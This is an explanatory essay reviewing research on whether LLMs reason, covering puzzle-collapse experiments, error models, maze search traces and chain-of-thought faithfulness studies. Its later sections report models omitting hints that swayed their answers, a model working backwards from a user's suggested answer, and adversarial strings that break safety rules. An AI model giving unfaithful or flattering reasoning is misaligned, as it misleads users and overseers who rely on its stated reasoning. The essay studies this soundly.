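| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
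| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. They also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a single wrong move made the attempt a failure.

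On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

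Two other results attracted as much attention as the collapse. As the puzzles got harder, the models produced more intermediate tokens until accuracy was about to collapse, then produced fewer, although they were mostly far below their output limits. The fall was steepest for o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one.

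The second result is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the Checker Jumping algorithm is a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck, so a model given that algorithm still had to find the solution.

### Which replies survived

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Claude Opus, was the best-known reply. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Marcus used this to dismiss the paper in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But some of its arguments are right, and we can check them without knowing how serious Lawsen was.

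He was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so failing these puzzles doesn't count against a model. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from a revised version of the paper, but replied that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits. He estimated ten tokens per move, so a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and R1 were allowed. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. The models also made their first error early in the ten-disk puzzle, typically around move 100 of the 1,023 required.

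His third argument was that models sometimes don't list every move even when they can produce the method. One output included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they almost always produced a correct one, though he ran too few trials to be sure of the rate. Calling an abbreviated answer a failure of reasoning would be unfair, but abbreviation can't excuse an illegal move near the beginning. The correct programs are weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and the code had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

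In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the first two replies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle size. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks, so a shortage of output tokens doesn't explain the collapse. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of their failures, the two copies made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing.

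Results on River Crossing were much better once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes about 200 trips. That puzzle is easier than its length suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without anyone leaving their own agent. Gemini often failed the far shorter puzzle of five pairs and a boat for three, which has no such easy pattern. It did solve the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed.

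### Can small errors explain the collapse?

A sudden collapse looks like the point where a model's ability runs out. But if a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the solution, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so success falls quickly even though the model is equally good at every move:

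| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

Some of Apple's figures are close to this pattern. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce the first figure and a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, a batch of 25 attempts would contain no successes about 47% of the time. Small errors would also explain why providing the algorithm didn't help. If a model already has the method but makes slips in applying it, providing the method won't prevent them.

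Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of slips, the random draw of each token. They ran R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token, and the model collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. On the eight-disk puzzle, its score fell from 18.2% to zero. This shows that the random draw wasn't the main cause of the collapse, but a network can still slip at temperature zero if it gives a wrong token the highest probability.

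Their data on first errors provide a better objection to the constant-error explanation. If the error rate per move were the same at every size, Claude should make its first mistake at about the same move with ten disks as with twelve. It got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If these are averages over 25 attempts, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Claude's error rate apparently rose with the number of disks, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

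Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the constant-error formula fits badly. In their account, a network that processes many similar tokens gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors build up over the length of the task until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and a number $q$ of plausible ways to go wrong. When $q = 2$, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

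$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}.$$

If $r$ were 0.00001, for example, accuracy would be above 99.9% at 100 moves but fall to 67% at 300 and 10% at 1,000.

To test this, they always used the ten-disk puzzle and asked for only the first $c$ moves, so they could vary the length without changing the puzzle. They numbered the disks at random, which made a memorized solution useless, and supplied a rule for which disk to move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is third from the right, and moves the third-smallest disk. The accuracy of R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models still collapsed as the list of moves got longer, and the formula fitted it well. But a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many things, so this shows only that accumulated noise could cause the collapse. Their multiplication experiment is more persuasive. When prompted to label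 each digit with its place, which should make similar digits harder to confuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

If slips are the problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by asking for one move at a time and taking a vote among repeated answers. If each answer were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine would be wrong about once in 80 million moves, and the whole solution would be right almost 99% of the time. The researchers had already divided the task into steps, so the model didn't have to plan anything. Still, a system built from LLM calls made more than a million correct moves, so it's hard to blame the original collapse on an inability to make the right move.

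Occasional errors can't explain the early River Crossing failures. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve it 90% of the time. To fail it 95% of the time through independent mistakes, a model would need to get about one move in four wrong. The models Apple tested often broke the rules by the fourth move. I think this was the paper's best evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't apply unfamiliar rules consistently, although it received much less attention than the Tower of Hanoi results.

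### Small models trained from scratch

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles in training, but they couldn't check. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial setting where the researchers control every example. The models transform strings of letters, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters.

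The researchers then changed the task, its length or the format of the question. The models did well on problems like those in their training data and badly on problems that differed. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning in LLMs is "a brittle mirage" outside the training data.

This shows that a network can learn to produce correct step-by-step solutions without learning a method that works on new cases. So we can't infer that a model has a general method from its correct steps on familiar problems, whether the model is large or small. But the experiment can't show that large models lack such a method. Training on only a few letter transformations does little to favour a more general method, whereas training on mathematics, programs and ordinary prose might. Large models' training data are also so varied that it's often unclear which problems fall outside them.

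Small models can also generalize to some extent. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small networks on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks, and some of them got at least 99.75% of the tokens right with 12 disks. Whether they solved the whole puzzle depended on the random starting point of their training. Even if each move took only one token, a model with 99.75% accuracy and independent errors would complete all 4,095 moves only about once in 28,000 attempts. Scoring only complete solutions could therefore make it look as if these networks had learned almost nothing about larger puzzles.

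### Repetitions in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best, solving about 80% of its puzzles, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, which solved over 70%. Both handled River Crossing at every level, so the best models had largely overcome the most telling failure of 2025.

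The models still failed on harder puzzles, but not all on the same ones. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed by the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro was among those that collapsed, but it was the best at Checker Jumping and at logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Only GPT-5 Pro and one other of the six models solved Sudoku at the easiest level, and none solved it at a harder one. The models had to give the whole Sudoku grid as one string of 81 characters, and a wrongly formatted answer counted as a failure, which may account for some of these results.

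Utsho and colleagues argue that a model which really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula for accumulated errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a model that followed the algorithm with only rare slips would fail their test. The uneven results across the nine puzzles are better evidence for their view, because a general method of searching and checking should help with all of them.

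Models do much better when they can write and run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two leading models problems about circuits, in which each layer adds a step that depends on the previous ones. On deep circuits they got 1% right without tools and 88% with them. Shojaee and colleagues would not count this as better reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration, where the teacher wants to know what the student understands. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher quoted by The Decoder, asks why we should judge an LLM without the tools that ordinary chatbots already have. I think the tools belong in a test of what an AI system can do, but they make it harder to learn how the network itself solves problems.

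None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of *GSM-Symbolic* with the models of late 2026. Based on Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, I'd guess that it would do much better on most of these puzzles.

### Would people pass?

Apple's study had no human participants, so it can't show that people would have done better. The closest thing to a human baseline is for the Tower of London, a related puzzle with three balls and at most seven moves. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates from earlier psychological research that people need between 1 and 46 seconds to plan a solution. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs 1,023 moves. Someone who wrote down one move every five seconds would take 85 minutes, and even with 99.9% accuracy on each move would fail nearly two times out of three.

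Nobody would conclude that this person can't reason. If the person could explain the method and correct the error once we pointed it out, we would blame a lapse of attention. If someone broke the rules by the fourth move of an 11-move puzzle and couldn't see what was wrong, we might judge them more harshly, but we would still conclude only that they hadn't understood that puzzle. Psychologists have long used river-crossing puzzles in experiments because intelligent adults get stuck on them.

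People also make mistakes like the one about the kiwis. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. They had apparently learned to expect every school problem to have an answer they could get from the numbers, and this habit overrode their sense of what the question meant. The same children could surely reason about everyday matters, such as who had taken their toys.

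A perfect score wouldn't prove that a model is reasoning either. A ten-line program can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake, and nobody thinks the program is reasoning.

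## Whether the step-by-step text is the model's reasoning

Most of the puzzle experiments scored only the final answers. Reasoning models also produce pages of text before each answer, and many people treat that text as a record of how the model reached it. Nobody disputes that producing this text improves the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the text lead to the answer by steps a reader could check, or whether the text only makes the right answer more probable. They set aside whether the steps resemble human thought, and they exclude the summaries that companies show to users.

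The step-by-step text can be valid, influential or faithful, and these are separate properties. Suppose a model adds 47 + 38 + 29 + 56 by writing 85, then 114, then 170. The steps are valid because each sum is right. They are influential if changing 85 to 95 would change the answer to 180. They are faithful if they report what produced the answer. They would be unfaithful if the network already had 170 after reading the question and added the other numbers because worked sums usually contain them. Validity doesn't determine influence, because an answer can depend on a wrong step or be unaffected by a correct one. Most experiments measure only one of these properties, but people often cite the results as evidence about all three.

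### Why a longer output can do more

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer passes its results only to higher layers, at the same position in the text or at later ones. A result can return to the bottom layer only as a token in the input. So without intermediate tokens, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do one after another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of intermediate tokens it writes before answering. If standard conjectures in computer science are true, a transformer that answers at once can't solve some simple sequential problems, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Intermediate tokens help very little if their number grows only with the logarithm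 of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, but they don't show that training will find those parameters. They also don't require the text to be readable. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to output rows of dots before answering, and on some problems the dots helped. Dots carry no results from one step to the next, so they could only have helped by letting the network do more computation in parallel. A long chain of dependent steps needs tokens that carry the intermediate results, so there is good reason to expect informative text on hard sequential problems, though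 the information could be in a form that no reader would recognize.

### Search traces in mazes

R1's working is in ordinary language, so it is hard to say exactly when a step is wrong. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, who include Kambhampati, trained models on text that a program can check. The problem was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search method called A-star solves it by keeping a list of cells to explore and repeatedly choosing the cell $n$ with the lowest

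$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell 12 steps from the start, with the goal five columns and three rows away, gets 12 + 8 = 20. The search trace lists every cell that A-star adds to the list or finishes with, along with these two numbers.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and its path. A checker replayed the networks' traces and rejected any with an illegal operation. A network trained and tested on mazes without loops found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a fully valid trace. For a network trained and tested on mazes with scattered walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. In a separate test on problems that needed longer traces than any in training, 16.2% of paths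 were correct at the longest lengths, and about half of those followed a valid trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that valid traces and correct paths are only loosely connected. That seems too strong for the familiar mazes, where nearly all the correct paths had valid traces. Even the result on the longest traces is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Those traces were 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, or about 850 operations, and one error made a trace invalid. A network that got each operation right 99.92% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a valid trace only about half the time. An error in a dead end also need not affect the path. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study using the same type of maze, found that networks could reproduce traces thousands of tokens long without an error on more than 90% of test mazes.

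The next experiment is much harder to explain away. The researchers kept every maze and its correct path but gave it the search trace from a different maze. The networks trained on these swapped traces produced no valid traces at all, but they usually found at least as many correct paths:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | With matching traces | With swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
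| No loops | No loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A reader can't get to the right path by following a search through the wrong maze. The networks must have found the path some other way, and the extra tokens helped for a reason unrelated to what the traces describe. The tokens may have worked like the rows of dots.

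The training method may also be part of the explanation. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes a network of only 8 million parameters that learned to predict many steps of a path at once. It solved 85.5% of mazes of this size without any traces, while a network nearly twice as large, trained in the usual way to predict the next token, solved 13.3%. So a transformer can solve most of these mazes without intermediate steps, and the low scores from training on paths alone are partly due to next-token training.

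When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When a trace's relevance is unpredictable, a network can neither rely on the trace nor safely ignore it, which might explain the dip.

The researchers also applied reinforcement learning on checked answers, the kind of training that DeepSeek used for R1. For the network trained on scattered walls with matching traces, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network trained on mazes without loops, the share with valid traces rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Training with a reward that ignores the trace can therefore keep traces valid or make many of them invalid.

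Kambhampati's group found something similar with pre-trained models from the Llama and Qwen families. They divided questions into smaller ones with checkable answers and trained the models on the resulting steps. The models often reached correct final answers after incorrect steps. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. In a related study, R1's long, wandering traces worked best for training another model, but people rated them the least interpretable of the traces they saw.

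### Tokens as additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a different way to think about intermediate tokens, as text that the model learns to add to its own prompt. For a task $T$, some addition $PA$ may make a correct answer more likely:

$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA), T)) > P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T), T)).$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves $T$. Training then has to find a function that supplies a useful addition for each task,

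$$PA = f_\theta(T, \text{LLM}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. A reasoning model combines both jobs, since the same network generates the addition and then answers with it in the input.

The added text doesn't have to make sense to people to satisfy the formula. Kambhampati and colleagues, who describe the proposal as speculative, mention strings of apparent gibberish that get a model to break its safety rules when added to a prompt. The proposal works well as a neutral description, but it can't settle the dispute, because a correct derivation also satisfies the formula. In the sum above, "85, 114" makes 170 more likely, and a meaningless string might too. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the text and see what happens to the answer.

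### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence they restarted the model 100 times, letting it generate a new sentence and continue to an answer. They kept the runs in which the new sentence $T$ differed in meaning from the original $S$, and compared the answers with those from runs that kept $S$:

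$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big].$$

The quantity $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. If the model got the right answer 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% without it, and its wrong answers were always the same, the sentence's importance would be about 0.58.

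One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first used a plausible shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. At sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal, and its chance of ending with the right answer rose sharply. It obtained 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 bits, noted the conflict with 20, and eventually explained the difference by the leading zero. A reader could check each of these steps, and the switch to decimal clearly affected the outcome.

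Across the 20 responses, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that calculated. This may be because the calculations usually follow once the model has chosen a plan, so replacing one sentence rarely prevents them. When the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, the calculations seemed most important, and the turn at sentence 13 had no visible effect.

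This is roughly how R1-Zero's "aha moment" should have been tested. A change of course in the text can improve the answer, as DeepSeek supposed, and it can do so without any sudden realization. Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. The researchers inserted the word, so the improvement evidently didn't depend on the model first noticing a mistake.

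Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers only 20 responses from one fairly small model. They also chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where the text could most affect the answer. On an easy problem, the model might reach the same answer whatever the text contained.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Faithfulness is harder to test because researchers need to know what produced an answer. They usually introduce a cause themselves, by asking a multiple-choice question and then asking it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check the intermediate tokens for any mention of it.

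In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models on 498 questions. Young scored the results twice, once using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and once using a keyword search, with unclear cases sent to three other models.

| Model | Anthropic, 2025 | Young, Claude as judge | Young, keywords and three judges |
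|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Not tested | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not tested | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Not tested | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Not tested | 39.7% | 37.1% |

R1's rate was 39%, 75% or 95%, depending on the experiment. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and R1 may also have changed between the tests. The two scoring methods differed most on the hint about a professor's opinion, where one gave 54% and the other 97%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the argument depended on the hint. The results can reasonably differ when the text mentions the professor's opinion but argues for the same option on unrelated grounds. A single rate is hard to interpret without knowing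 the hint and the scoring rule.

Some of the unmentioned hints may also have had no effect. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so any switch to the suggested option counted as the hint's influence. The weakest text hint, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, produced switches in 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. If the altered prompt alone changed 9% of answers, and a third of those happened to land on the suggested option, 3% of runs would be false positives. More than a quarter of the supposed cases would then have no influence to report. (The 9% is invented, but answers to hard questions do change with small changes in wording.)

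Using keyword matching, Young found that the intermediate tokens mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answers in about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what came before. Either way, anyone who sees only the final answer misses evidence in the intermediate tokens.

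*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's step-by-step text can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because no short narrative can include everything that affects a network's output. That is fair, but leaving out a hint that changed the answer is a large omission. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that mentioning every hint isn't enough either, because the model's other steps might have no effect on the answer.

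Models can also give misleading explanations without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes argued for the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

The strongest evidence that the text does reflect the model's reasoning comes from an August 2025 study by METR, the group that measures time horizons. It tested hints that a model had to work through before it could use them, and the intermediate tokens almost always showed the model using the hint. As the theory of fixed layers would suggest, a network can adopt a professor's opinion in a single pass but can't easily decode a complicated hint without producing intermediate tokens. The text is probably least reliable about simple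 influences and more informative about long calculations.

Planted hints may be less useful for testing current models. Anthropic has reported that some of its newer models use them much less often, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few cases to measure.

### Does a longer output mean a harder problem?

Companies often describe longer outputs as more thinking. In 2025, De Varda and colleagues gave this idea some support by reporting that reasoning models produce more tokens on problems that take people longer. In a published reply, Vankov and colleagues argue that this correlation doesn't show that people and models solve the problems in the same way. The correlation is weak evidence of a shared method, because problems that need more steps would take almost any solver longer.

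In the maze experiments, how closely the length of a network's output tracked a maze's difficulty depended on how familiar that type of maze was. For a network trained on mazes without loops, ranking new mazes of that kind by output length gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of A-star's search, with a correlation of 0.98. On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. The network was also tested on 100 grids with open space between the start and the goal, which were unfamiliar but easy, since A-star has almost nothing to do on them. It solved five, and on many of them it produced tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000.

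### Looking inside the network

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation against the network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that respond to recognizable things such as a place or a type of number. They traced how features affected each other, then changed some of them to test whether the tracing was right.

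Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features related to Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin without producing a token for it. This is good evidence that the model had not just memorized "Dallas" together with "Austin", and it shows that a network can combine facts without writing out the steps.

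When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its output described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was valid arithmetic, but it did not match how the model had computed the answer.

In a third case, the model showed its working before giving the answer. The researchers asked it for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The researchers traced the model's features and found that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would fit. A reader of the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation with one wrong number.

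Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model without the later reasoning training, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These cases therefore show what can happen inside a model but not how often.

More recent work uses probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a probe applied before the first intermediate token predicted as well as another LLM that had read the whole text whether a model would use a hint. Some of what determines the answer is apparently present from the start. But the probe could also succeed by detecting that a question is hard for the model, since a model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it has no good answer. Probes applied after the text did better than the LLM reader,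 so the network's activity contained useful information that the reader hadn't found in the text.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) follow the activity through the model's layers at every token and train a classifier to detect where the text becomes unfaithful. Tools like this could eventually remove the need to trust the text, but they require access to the network's internals, which outsiders don't have for Astra or Claude.

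### From small mazes to frontier models

The swapped-trace experiment shows that intermediate tokens can improve answers without describing how the network finds them, but it doesn't show that frontier models work this way. The maze networks were trained to copy traces that the researchers chose, including irrelevant ones. Reinforcement learning on a large model favors text that comes before right answers, so a useful derivation is more likely to be reinforced than a useless one. The mazes could also be solved without intermediate steps. A long proof or a large program probably requires them, and their results have to be stored somewhere.

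GPT-6 Astra's notes in the ARC-AGI-3 games are a small example. In the Standard harness, a plan for later moves could have an effect only if it was in those notes, and readers could understand some of the notes.

Other results suggest the problem extends beyond mazes. The experiments on question answering used ordinary pre-trained models, and the usual reward for reasoning models still depends mainly on the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues expect readable text to become rarer as labs do more of this kind of training. Outsiders can't check whether that has happened in the leading models whose intermediate tokens are hidden.

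The evidence best fits a middle position. On hard problems, the text often contains steps that affect the answer, and a reader can check some of them. But it can also leave out a decisive influence or show a calculation that the network didn't do. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens may sometimes have an interpretable meaning, and argue only that users can't rely on it. Their advice to check the solution itself is sound where a good checker exists, such as Lean for formal proofs. Where there isn't one, as with a business plan or a medical opinion, the text may still be worth reading to look for possible errors, though it can't show that the conclusion is correct.

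### Do people explain themselves any better?

People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would make them, without access to the real cause.

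This closely resembles the hint experiments, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 would fit their theory well. So an unfaithful explanation can't by itself show that a system doesn't reason, unless we also say that the shoppers don't reason. But the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, while intermediate tokens come before the answer and can affect it. The tokens are more like the figures someone writes during a long multiplication. Those figures reveal little about how the person knew that 7 × 8 is 56, but a mistake in one of them will usually make the answer wrong.

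## The dispute over the words "thinking", "reasoning" and "understanding"

We readily say that someone doing long multiplication on paper is thinking, even though the written working doesn't show how they knew that 7 × 8 is 56. But people object when a company puts the word "thinking" on a chatbot's menu. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, but the rest is about what readers will take the word to imply.

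The complaint is much older than LLMs. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a critique of his own field in a professional newsletter. According to Dr. Dobb's, it described three main mistakes, one of which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of its purpose. McDermott objected to names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The name doesn't change how the computer runs the code, but people read it and believe it. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", according to a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) copies from a later paper. McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

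The phrase "until proven innocent" means that a programmer can use such a name if there is enough evidence for it besides the name itself. Calling a routine SORT is fair because anyone can give it a list and check that the list comes back in order, and the check would work just as well if the routine were called G0035. Calling a routine UNDERSTAND is not fair if the name is most of the evidence that it understands.

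The same test applies to many current product names. Gemini 4 Neon has "thinking levels", OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.2 called Thinking, and companies bill customers for hidden "reasoning tokens". Suppose we rename all of these G0034. Models still usually do better on hard mathematics with more G0034, and more of it still costs more. But we'd have no reason to assume that the G0034 text explains the answer, or that a model with G0034 set to "none" answers without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high on ARC-AGI-3 at that setting as at its best, and we can learn very little from the setting's name about how it did so.

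Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extended the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to test. A high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", when a machine has only beaten people on one set of questions. The name ARC-AGI, in which ARC stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus", contains two disputed terms, "reasoning" and "artificial general intelligence".

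Names can also make a model sound worse than it is. If we call a system "autocomplete", it seems incapable of proving a famous conjecture, but nobody would assume that about a system called G0034. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that several such slogans, including "stochastic parrots", began as analogies with a limited purpose. People then repeated them as complete accounts of what LLMs are.

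### The case for restraint

The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan urges caution in applying words such as "understanding" to LLMs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a program called BOT. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that a person is asking, wants her to have the answer, and could look at a map if she doubted him. BOT is an LLM with software that inserts Alice's question into a script for a conversation between a user and a clever assistant. The LLM continues the script with "Burundi" because that is a likely continuation. Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing the fact. An LLM also continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", but the completed phrase doesn't state a fact that the LLM could know.

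Shanahan accepts many everyday uses of mental words. People say that a phone thinks it's in the car park, and this is harmless because nobody tries to persuade the phone otherwise. He considers LLMs a riskier case, partly because a model can do better on reasoning problems after a user tells it to "think step by step", which makes the model very tempting to see as human-like. But this improvement also gives some support to the other side, because it is a practical reason to talk about the model as thinking.

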